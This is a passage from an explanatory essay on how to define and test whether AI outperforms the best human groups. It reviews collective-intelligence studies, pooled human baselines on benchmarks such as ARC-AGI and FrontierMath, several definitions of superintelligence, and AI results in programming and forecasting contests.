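Researchers have also studied whether some groups are generally more intelligent than others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, much as individuals do across the tasks in an IQ test. A group's score on this general factor was only weakly related to its members' average intelligence or to that of its most intelligent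 member. It was more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, concluded nearly the opposite, that members' own IQs explain most of the difference between groups. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. They found support for the general factor and concluded that how members work together matters more than their individual skill. Woolley and Thomas Malone worked on both this study and the original, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Hu and colleagues also cite a review of 21 studies that found collective intelligence only on well-structured tasks, such as those with verifiable answers.

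A general factor would help predict which of two groups will do better, but not whether either can beat its best member. Hu and colleagues have the most informative data on that question, though the data come from short laboratory tasks. A surgical team or a research group has years to learn whom to trust with which problem, which should reduce process loss. But knowing who the expert is may not be enough. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of AI agents did worse than their best member even when told who that was.

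### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against "the World", a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part. Four young players recommended moves, participants discussed them on a public forum, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

Chess is a poor fit for the pooling formula. Players can check that a move wins a piece, but they often can't confirm that a quiet move is best until much later, when they can't take it back. If only a few strong players see why it is best, the others can outvote them. The World team reduced this problem because many voters relied on the analysis of its stronger players, especially 15-year-old Irina Krush.

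Kasparov was not a member of the World team, so his win against it does not show whether a group can outplay its best member. The World may have played better than Krush or anyone else on the team would have alone and still lost to a stronger opponent. The game is often cited as evidence that crowds cannot outthink a genius, but it shows only that tens of thousands of people, with a day for each move, lost one game to the best individual player.

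### How pooling changes the human baseline

The difference between a typical person and a group also affects the scores that researchers use to judge AI. ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. When the benchmark came out, ARC Prize (2025) listed two human scores, 60% for the average test-taker and 100% for a panel of "at least 2 humans".

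No individual had to score 100% to produce the second figure. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that 407 people worked individually in 90-minute sessions and earned $5 for every puzzle they solved. About nine or ten people attempted each puzzle, and according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation excluded any puzzle that fewer than two people solved. The pooled score on the remaining puzzles was therefore bound to be 100%. Even without this exclusion, pooling would have produced a score close to 100%. If nine people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will solve it more than 99% of the time.

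The average person's score is uncertain. Grouping the results by puzzle, Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 75% of attempts. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* argues that easy training puzzles raise this figure, and estimates 53% or lower for the puzzles used to rank AI systems. Its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on those puzzles. The post also mentions that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, well above the average person and below the panel.

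Other benchmarks show a similar gap:

| Test | Average score | Pooled score | Rule for the pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation puzzles | 64% | 99% | At least one of ten people solved it |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | 100% | At least two people solved it |
| ARCANA | 69% | 96% | At least two people solved it |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 42% | 100% | At least two people finished it |
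| FrontierMath competition | 19% | 35% | At least one of eight teams solved it |

In *ARCANA* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, the gap is partly due to knowledge. Only one of six participants knew Kepler's second law of planetary motion, and that person solved the puzzle that depends on it. For ARC-AGI-3, the 42% comes from adding up the results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, where people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts across the 25 public games. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is true of the panel as a group, but a typical person finishes fewer than half of them on a first attempt.

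Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives a baseline for teams on FrontierMath, the research organisation's set of very difficult mathematics problems. It describes a 2025 competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which roughly 40 subject experts and exceptional undergraduates competed in eight teams of four or five. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet, but not generative AI.

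The average team solved 19% of the problems, while OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved 22%, or 5 of the 23. Combined, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. These included all five that the model solved. The model's lead over the average team is so small that it could easily be luck, but the model did clearly worse than the teams combined. Much stronger models have since replaced o4-mini, but the human scores are still useful.

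Epoch AI considers the average too low as a measure of human ability, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. It considers the pooled score too high, because the teams had eight tries at each problem and the model had one. It puts human performance on the competition problems between the two, at about 20–30%. More time would probably also have helped the teams. People who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on just their favourite problem, whereas the model took 5 to 20 minutes on each.

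The pooled score is much lower than the Lorge–Solomon formula predicts. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight teams together would have solved about 81% of the problems. They solved only 35%, presumably because the problems differed greatly in difficulty and the teams tended to solve the same easier ones. When *p* is an average over many problems, adding more teams of the same kind would therefore help much less than the formula predicts.

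A pooled score also does not measure how well people would do if they worked together. The eight teams competed and did not talk to each other. If all 40 participants had cooperated, someone with the right answer might have failed to convince the rest, which would have lowered the score. But a topologist from one team might also have finished a problem that a number theorist from another had half solved. Nobody has tested this, so we don't know whether the 40 together would have scored more or less than 35%.

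### Are companies, states or science already superintelligent?

A large organisation can do things that no individual could, so some people argue that superintelligence already exists. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. Speed superintelligence thinks much faster than a person, and quality superintelligence thinks much better. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

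According to AISafety.info, an introductory website, Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more powerful than the groups that exist now, so no present-day company meets his definition. This leaves open how far existing organisations surpass individuals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that the answer depends on whether the work divides well. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any single engineer could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. He also cites Kasparov's win over the World at chess.

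A company could instead ask all its employees for a strategy and choose the best one. This helps, but each additional employee adds less. If the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 independent ideas is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The managers must also recognise the best idea. If they have no reliable way of testing a strategy, they may well reject one that only its inventor understands.

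Speed also limits what a group can do. AISafety.info points out that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute. It also argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. That seems likely, but Einstein did not solve every stage of the problem alone. He needed the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 19th century and which Einstein learned with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann.

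The case for treating organisations as intelligent agents relies on defining intelligence broadly, as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Companies gather information, make plans and pursue profit under changing conditions, and they can hire people with skills they lack. Someone who judges intelligence wholly by behaviour, as Chalmers does, has no obvious reason to exclude a system because its parts are people. Yudkowsky accepts much of this on Arbital, writing that because companies consist of humans, they have general intelligence and can plan strategically or deceive people.

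He objects that companies are worse at strategy than this suggests, and often worse than their own smartest employee. Their members also have their own goals, so an executive may pass up a profitable plan for fear of personal liability. Defenders of the analogy can reply that individuals have conflicting desires too, and we still call them agents. The stronger objection is that a company can replace its staff or reorganise its departments, but cannot redesign the human brains that do most of its thinking. Good, by contrast, expected an ultraintelligent machine to design a better machine.

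The same distinctions apply to states. A government can count a population of millions, which no individual could do in a lifetime, because thousands of officials can each count one district. But only a few people may decide whether to accept a ceasefire, and they cannot test the choice beforehand. On such decisions, a state is roughly as intelligent as the people who make them, and sometimes less.

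Science is the strongest candidate for a superhuman group, because it combines both main advantages of groups. Researchers can divide a field into thousands of separate problems, and they can often verify a solution they could not have found themselves, by checking a proof or repeating an experiment. Over decades, they have produced knowledge that no individual could have produced or could now learn in full. But science has no such advantage at tasks that cannot be divided among people, such as writing a good novel, which is partly why Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes it.

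## How can superiority over the best human collectives be defined?

A definition of superiority over the best groups of people has to specify how large the groups are, how long they work and how far ahead of them a machine must be. Several recent proposals do this, but with very different thresholds. One compares the machine with everyone alive, and another with a research field that has only the technology of 2010. A third uses a statistical test that a machine could pass with a tiny lead.

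### Everyone alive for a year

The (*t*,*n*)-AGI framework describes an AI system by the people it can beat, starting with individuals. A *t*-AGI beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI, for example, would be better than people at recognising objects in a photograph or spotting an ungrammatical sentence. A one-hour AGI would be better at diagnosing patients or sitting exams, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or writing a new operating system. The framework predicts that a one-year AGI would beat people at practically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into smaller parts.

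A (*t*,*n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. The framework's author thinks of superintelligence as roughly a (one year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

The two numbers are useful for describing systems that are ahead of individuals but behind groups, although they don't rank all systems. A machine could beat a thousand people who have a day and lose to ten people who have a year, or the reverse, because the larger group is more likely to include someone who already knows an obscure fact, while the smaller group has time to learn a new subject.

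The time limit covers only the work itself, so if a physicist answers a question in one second, the ten years she took to understand it do not count. The framework does not limit the machine's computing time. Its author expects this to matter little, because a machine that can do a task at all will usually need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. That may be right, but few people would call a machine superior if it needed a large data centre for a month to match what a team does in an afternoon.

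### A research field with 2010 technology

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares the machine with a much smaller group that has more time. Google DeepMind (2026) released the first version on 12 June, and the report has since been revised.

They use "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as one person, with median human ability on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level of the Levels of AGI grid, but that level sets a higher standard, the median of skilled adults. They treat intelligence as a continuum, so they do not try to locate either threshold exactly. They take this idea of a continuum from the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of performance across all computable tasks.

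They define an ASI as an AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They chose groups partly because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working at once. It would then be hard to say whether to compare it with a person or an organisation, and setting the threshold above both avoids the question.

Genewein and colleagues define a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. Groups often do worse than their best member, so the definition allows the collective to have that member do the work alone.

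In their more concrete version, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010, including its textbooks. That is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also need much less time, perhaps a tenth or less.

The definition sets the experts' starting technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. If the experts could use any technology, they could build an ASI and have it solve the problem. No machine could outperform such a group by much, so nothing would count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would not be enough to build an ASI starting from 2010 technology.

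A fixed date also keeps the threshold constant, so researchers could compare a machine built in 2027 with one built in 2035. But the comparison becomes easier over time, because newer machines can use tools that experts in 2010 lacked. Those experts would have to predict protein shapes without AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for the task, while a modern machine could use it or something better. A system might therefore outperform the whole field as it was in 2010 and still lose to a present-day laboratory with good software. To test whether a machine is ahead of people now, researchers would have to give the people current tools and exclude only the machine itself and others like it.

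Chalmers did not count speed towards intelligence, whereas Genewein and colleagues want an ASI to be both better and faster. They give a figure only for speed, and any reliable lead in quality seems to be enough.

### Why person-years are a poor measure

If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 experts, ten years of their work is 200,000 person-years. Humanity working for one year would supply 8 billion person-years, or 40,000 times as much. The (one year, 8 billion) threshold is not necessarily 40,000 times higher, because what a group can achieve is not proportional to its total labour.

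Suppose a project has some steps that must happen one after another, which take *s* years however many people help, and *W* person-years of work that people can share. A group of *n* people then needs *s* + *W*/*n* years. This assumes that everyone has the necessary skills and that coordination costs nothing, both of which favour the larger group. Here are two invented projects:

| Project | Steps in sequence | Shared work | 20,000 experts with ten years | 8 billion people with one year |
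|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and testing a drug | 3 years | 100,000 person-years | Finish after 8 years | Would need just over 3 years, so they run out of time |
| Translating the world's archives | 1 month | 1 million person-years | Would need about 50 years, so they run out of time | Finish after about a month |

The smaller group succeeds with the drug because patients need time to respond to it, and a billion extra researchers cannot speed that up. Humanity succeeds with the archives because people can do almost all the work at the same time. Neither group is better at everything, so neither threshold is simply higher than the other.

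A definition based on the *best* human groups should therefore cover a range of group sizes and working times. It could require the machine to beat any group of up to 8 billion people working for up to ten years. This would be at least as demanding as either proposal on every task, as long as the people had the same tools.

### Can people still add anything?

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as together with a large group of people. This definition doesn't require choosing which year's technology the people may use, because they can use the machine itself.

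A stricter test than outperforming a group of people is whether they can still improve the system's work. Suppose a system translates 96 of 100 letters without a serious mistake, and a team of translators manages 90. The system outperforms the team. But if the translators can correct three of the system's four faulty translations without adding mistakes of their own, they and the system together get 99 letters right, so the translators are not yet obsolete.

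Researchers have run many small-scale experiments of this kind. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' *g* (the gap between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

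The result depended heavily on who was stronger to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Three tasks from the same set of experiments illustrate the difference, and two of them give the clearest contrast:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
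|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI's answer. The participants could correct many of the AI's mistakes about birds, but with the hotel reviews they apparently overruled it too often when it was right.

In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis of generative AI (systems that produce text or images), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract the figures, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). Excluding the most unusual experiments shrinks this gap to −0.20.

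The two analyses have the same authors but hardly any studies in common, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that people often combine badly with AI. In the newer analysis, however, the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and the comparison with AI alone uses only 54 experiments.

These results don't show that people are already close to obsolete. In the hotel review experiment, the AI did better alone than with human help, so on that one task it would pass a careless version of the obsolescence test. But it was wrong about more than a quarter of the reviews, and nobody would call it superintelligent. Adding people lowered the score because they worked with the AI in an unhelpful way, so the result is little evidence of what they could have contributed.

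In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In the newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, although they warn that other differences between the experiments could explain this.

A fair obsolescence test would therefore look for the best way of adding people to the machine. If people can leave the machine's answer alone, the best combination can never be worse than the machine, so the test needs to measure how much better it can be. An experiment that tries only one poor arrangement cannot measure this. Existing experiments also use participants such as doctors, students and crowdworkers, who are far from being a coordinated group of thousands of experts.

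Genewein and colleagues set the obsolescence definition aside for two reasons. First, it could set a much higher threshold than their main definition does if people can keep using AI to improve their own abilities. Second, they think it is misleading, because even if people could no longer add useful thinking, someone would still have to direct the machine towards results that people want. For example, a machine might design a kitchen without help, but it would still have to find out whether the owner likes to cook with friends.

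### A statistical test

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) borrows its idea from a scale that ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. Its AI scale runs from level 0, for software that follows a fixed script, to level 5, for superintelligence. Level 4, "Full AGI", requires parity with human professionals in every domain tested, along with other abilities such as long-term planning.

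At level 5, the system must beat "expert ensembles". Examiners divide the test into domains and give both sides a score between 0 and 1 on every task. In each domain, they calculate how far ahead the system is:

margin = mean lead ÷ (standard deviation of the leads ÷ √number of tasks)

The standard deviation measures how much the lead varies from task to task. Chojecki suggests a margin of at least 2, which researchers often treat as good evidence that a difference is not due to luck.

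If the system leads by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 over 100 tasks, the margin is 0.04 ÷ (0.2 ÷ 10) = 2, and the system passes. But a lead half as large passes too if the test has four times as many tasks, since 0.02 ÷ (0.2 ÷ 20) is also 2. If the leads follow a bell curve, we can also work out how often the system does better than the experts:

| Mean lead | Tasks | Margin | Tasks on which the system does better |
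|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 100 | 2.0 | 58% |
| 0.02 | 400 | 2.0 | 54% |
| 0.002 | 40,000 | 2.0 | 50.4% |
| 0.15 | 5 | 1.7 | 77% |

The last system fails, although its lead is much larger than the others', because five tasks, the fewest Chojecki allows in a domain, are too few to rule out luck. The system in the third row passes although it is barely better than the experts, so a statistically significant lead can be small.

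Chojecki's scale is stricter about coverage. He sets a minimum share of 95% of domains but also requires the full margin in every domain, which, as he notes, makes the 95% minimum redundant. Suppose there are 20 domains and the system's true lead in each gives an expected margin of exactly 2. By chance, it would fall below the threshold in about half of them, and it would pass all 20 only about once in a million attempts. For a 90% chance of passing in every domain, it would need an expected margin of about 4.6. With 100 tasks per domain and the same standard deviation, that means a lead of about 0.09.

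The comparison group is less clear. Chojecki doesn't specify how large the ensembles are and allows examiners to use the best automated systems instead of people. A machine could therefore reach level 5 without being compared directly with a human group.

His other conditions for level 5 include low costs, a steady stream of successful new tools, and self-improvement that mostly does not slow down. These suit a scale of autonomy, but they do not measure superiority. A machine that outperformed every research institute in the world would not reach level 5 if it had stopped improving itself.

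Chojecki also proves that a system at level 3, which he calls "Baby AGI", will reach level 5 in finite time under certain assumptions. These assumptions already contain much of the conclusion, because one of them is that the system's margin over the experts keeps growing at some minimum rate, in every domain, until it reaches the threshold.

### Grades, games and gaps

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues against building superintelligence, which he describes as something that could replace companies, nations or even civilisation as a whole, rather than individuals. He defines full AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people.

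*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter on the website of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, divides general-purpose AI into four grades. "Human-competitive" systems perform tasks at an average human level. "Expert-competitive" systems perform most tasks at expert level but have limited autonomy. Full AGI can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level without help. Superintelligence far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise".

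Full AGI is already very demanding on this scale. Aguirre asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of, including scientists, engineers and political leaders, combined into one person. But such a person would not necessarily outperform the ten working together. She would know everything they know and never have to explain an idea to a colleague, but at normal human speed, she could do only one thing at a time. The ten could interview ten witnesses in the time she took to interview one.

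Under Aguirre's definition, a superintelligence can be ahead in generality, quality, speed "and/or other measures". Read broadly, this would count a full AGI as superintelligent if it ran fast enough, even if its work were no better than the experts'. Genewein and colleagues would not accept this, because they treat speed as an additional requirement.

The economist Mehmet Ismail uses game theory instead in *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022). Ismail calls an AGI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game and does no worse than that person in any other. Human experts must also judge its play to be no worse than average in every game. An AGI outperforms an opponent if it has a higher expected payoff when both sides take each role equally often. The first two conditions resemble weak dominance in game theory, where one option is sometimes better than another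 and never worse.

Ismail compares the machine with one person, but we could replace that person with the best group for each task. The definition would then be very strict about coverage, because the machine would fail if any group did better at even one task. It would be very lenient about the size of the lead, because a machine that beat the best groups at a single task, such as a card game, and equalled them at everything else would count as superhuman.

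Ismail then proves that no such machine can exist if people can read its program, choose their best response to it and keep their own choices unpredictable. He uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The total prize grows each time someone continues, but each player wants to be the one who stops. Two players who reasoned backwards from the final move would stop immediately. In experiments with this version of the game, people nearly always continue at first, so they earn much more.

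A machine that usually stopped at once would therefore play worse than the average person. If it continued, a person who had read its program could work out when it was likely to stop, and stop just before it did. Either way, the machine would fail one of the conditions.

The result depends on what each side may see, so it shows little about intelligence. A weak chess player might also beat a champion if he knew all her replies in advance. But the result does show how much the conditions of a contest can matter. A definition that requires a machine never to lose must also specify whether people may study its program first.

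Another approach is to quantify "much better". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It measures this lead in multiples of the gap between top and typical experts. If the typical expert scores *M*, the top expert scores *B* and the required multiple is *k*, the AI must score at least *B* + *k*(*B* − *M*).

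In chess, for example, suppose a typical professional has a rating of 2,500, the best player has 2,800 and *k* is 2 (all illustrative figures). The gap is 300 points, so the machine needs to be rated 600 points above the best player, at 3,400. According to the standard rating formula, it would then win about 97% of the available points against that player, which is clearly more than a slight advantage.

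This method can fail when people already score close to the maximum. If a typical translator makes serious mistakes in 10 of 100 letters and the best translator in 4, the gap is 6. With *k* = 2, the machine would have to make serious mistakes in 12 fewer letters than the best translator, but even a perfect machine could only manage 4 fewer. Examiners would then need harder tasks or a different measure, such as speed or cost.

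The AI Futures Project compares the machine with the best individuals rather than with groups. The choice matters for work that a group can divide, such as aircraft design. We could adapt the definition by letting *B* stand for the best group and *M* for a typical one. Researchers would then have to measure how typical groups perform, which few have tried to do.

### What the definitions leave open

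The definitions make the same five choices as the classic ones, but they specify the people and the conditions in more detail:

| Definition | Tasks | People | Time and tools | Margin and reliability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (One year, 8 billion)-AGI | Cognitive tasks | All of humanity | One year for the people; machine's time open | Any lead; reliability open | Most |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | All human activity | Tens of thousands of experts, or the best individual | Ten years and 2010 technology; a tenth of the time for the machine | Any lead in quality; "reliably", without a figure | Virtually all |
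| Human obsolescence | General intelligence | A large group working with the machine | People can use the machine; otherwise open | Almost no gain from adding people; reliability open | Judged by an overall score |
| Level 5, Chojecki | Fixed set of test domains | Expert ensembles or the best automated systems | The same limits for both sides | Statistically significant average lead | Every domain |
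| Superintelligence, Aguirre | All domains | Collective human expertise | Speed can count as superiority | Far ahead; reliability open | All |
| Superhuman AGI, Ismail | Two-player games | One representative person | Both sides play each role | Higher expected payoff in at least one game, lower in none | All |
| ASI, AI Futures Project | Cognitive tasks | The best individuals | Open | A multiple of the gap between top and typical experts; reliability open | Virtually all |

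Genewein and colleagues give the best description of the human group that a machine must beat. The group can organise itself in whatever way suits the task, so a machine cannot win merely because the group was too large or badly run. The AI Futures Project has the most useful approach to the size of the machine's lead, at least where scores have no upper limit. None of the definitions states how often the machine must win.

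### What "systematically" should require

If a machine *systematically* outperforms the best human groups, we should be able to expect it to win the next contest. A high average is not enough to justify that expectation. Under Chojecki's test, a system with a mean lead of 0.04 passes even though the experts do better on 42 of 100 tasks.

A better rule would specify both a minimum lead and how often the machine must achieve it. If the machine had to lead by at least 0.1 on 90% of tasks, and its leads followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, it would need an average lead of about 0.36. That is nine times the lead that gave a margin of 2 on 100 tasks. Researchers would have to choose the minimum for each kind of task, because a difference of 0.1 might be trivial in an advertising slogan but very important in a cancer diagnosis.

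The machine should also meet this standard within each domain, since it could win 90% of all contests and still consistently lose to people at negotiation. A sensible rule might allow parity in a few domains, because most definitions use the phrase "virtually all", but no domains in which people are clearly better.

Examiners should draw the tasks at random from a domain described in advance, so that developers cannot choose them or train on them. The tasks should include work that suits groups, such as large engineering projects, as well as work that suits individuals. The human group should be free to divide the task, vote or leave everything to one expert, and should have the best tools available apart from the machine and its equivalents. If the group is given older tools, the claim of superiority should state the date of those tools.

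Finally, showing that a machine wins reliably requires repeated contests. If it wins 29 in a row, researchers can be 95% confident that it would win more than 90% of contests of that kind, because a machine that won exactly 90% would have such a streak less than 5% of the time. Running 29 contests is easy when the task is translating letters, but if 20,000 experts worked for ten years on each problem, 29 contests would take 5.8 million person-years in a single domain.

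## Where has AI outperformed human teams so far?

AI has beaten small human teams in at least one major contest, the 2025 final of the leading programming competition for universities. In forecasting, it has performed about as well as a team of ten professionals. Its other well-known victories, including the first AI win in a Metaculus Cup and one in a large study of persuasion, were over individuals. A 2026 study compared AI with 28 researchers but did not let the researchers work together or revise their ideas.

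### The 2025 programming final

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three students share one computer. At the 2025 world final, the teams had five hours to write programs to solve 12 problems. The best human team solved 11, and a system from OpenAI solved all 12.

According to OpenAI, quoted by VentureBeat, the system competed in an official AI track with the same five hours and problem files as the students, and the contest's judges assessed its programs alongside theirs. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 of the problems, but the hardest took nine attempts, according to an OpenAI post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. ICPC rules add 20 minutes to a team's time for each failed attempt at a problem it later solves. Time only separates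 teams that have solved the same number of problems, so the eight failed attempts would not have kept the system from first place.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, including one that no human team solved, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*. If the best team solved 11 problems and nobody solved the twelfth, then all the human teams combined also solved 11, one fewer than OpenAI's system. Gemini did worse than the best team but could still have helped it, since the best AI and human solutions together would have covered all 12 problems (Google DeepMind, 2025).

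Both sides had the same time limit, but three students sharing one keyboard have to take turns, while a system with enough computing power can work on every problem at once. That advantage would matter less against a larger group, which could also divide up the problems.

The result also comes from a single contest, whereas it would take 29 straight wins to show a success rate above 90%. Google DeepMind's internal tests suggest that a similar version of Gemini would have reached gold-medal level in the 2023 and 2024 finals too, but several teams win gold each year, so it might not have come first. Still, the ICPC result is a much clearer win than o4-mini's narrow lead over the average team in Epoch AI's mathematics competition.

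### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people forecast events, and its seasonal Cup includes questions such as how much a barrel of Brent crude oil will cost. Entrants earn the most points by being close to the right answer for as long as possible. AIs took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

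The bot beat individual entrants rather than a team, so its win does not establish that AI can outperform a group of forecasters. A better test would be to compare it with Metaculus's "community prediction", which combines users' forecasts, but Hindustan Times compares the bot only with the other entrants.

A crowd is usually harder to beat than its average member, because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose two neighbours forecast whether their landlord will repair the heating by Friday. One says 40% and the other 80%. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the distance from the truth, so lower is better:

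| | First neighbour (40%) | Second neighbour (80%) | Average of their scores | Score of their average forecast (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He repairs it | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| He does not | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Whatever the landlord does, the combined forecast scores better than the neighbours do on average. It does not beat the neighbour who turns out to be closer, but nobody knows in advance who that will be. An entrant who finishes first among hundreds may also have beaten the crowd, or may have been lucky on a few questions.

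Luck matters because the Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the previous Cup, in spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Hindustan Times says the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus (2026) calls the Cup its most popular human tournament and lets bots enter, although they can't win prizes.

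Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and describes them as less stringent than a direct contest, even though its author works with Preseen and so has a stake in the technology.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus also runs a more direct contest, in which ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as the bots. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then compares the combined forecast of the ten Pros with the combined forecast of ten leading bots. It chooses those bots by their results on other questions, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison.

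On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and *h* is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the right answer a 70% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%.

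The bots have nearly caught up, as the results in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, show:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
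| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The two 2026 results are consistent with parity but do not prove it. In the spring, the teams answered 99 questions, and Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the average score difference, so the bots could have been slightly better than the Pros or moderately worse. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the average score was almost even because the bots often won by more when they did win.

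Compared individually, however, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in the spring, and Wilson reports that four of ten did in the summer. The spring ranking overstates the Pros' lead because the leaderboard adds up points, which puts a bot that misses questions behind. The best bot answered 94 of the 99 questions and averaged 20.49 points on those, almost the same as the ninth-best Pro's 20.57.

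Combining bots' forecasts improves them, as it does people's, but only up to a point. In the summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the combined forecast of the best ten. Adding weak forecasters can pull the combined forecast away from what the strong forecasters would have given.

Metaculus calls both sides teams, but it calculates each team's forecast with a formula, taking the median of the individual forecasts for yes-or-no questions. The contest therefore measures the pooled judgement of ten professionals, but not how well they would do if they divided the research and argued until they agreed on a number.

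### Would discussion have helped the forecasters?

There is a dispute about whether AI has outperformed human teams on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction platforms, although the difference could easily be luck.

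The institute had last asked the superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it had to use statistics to estimate how well they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the people in the 2024 baseline worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in. The company cites experiments from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

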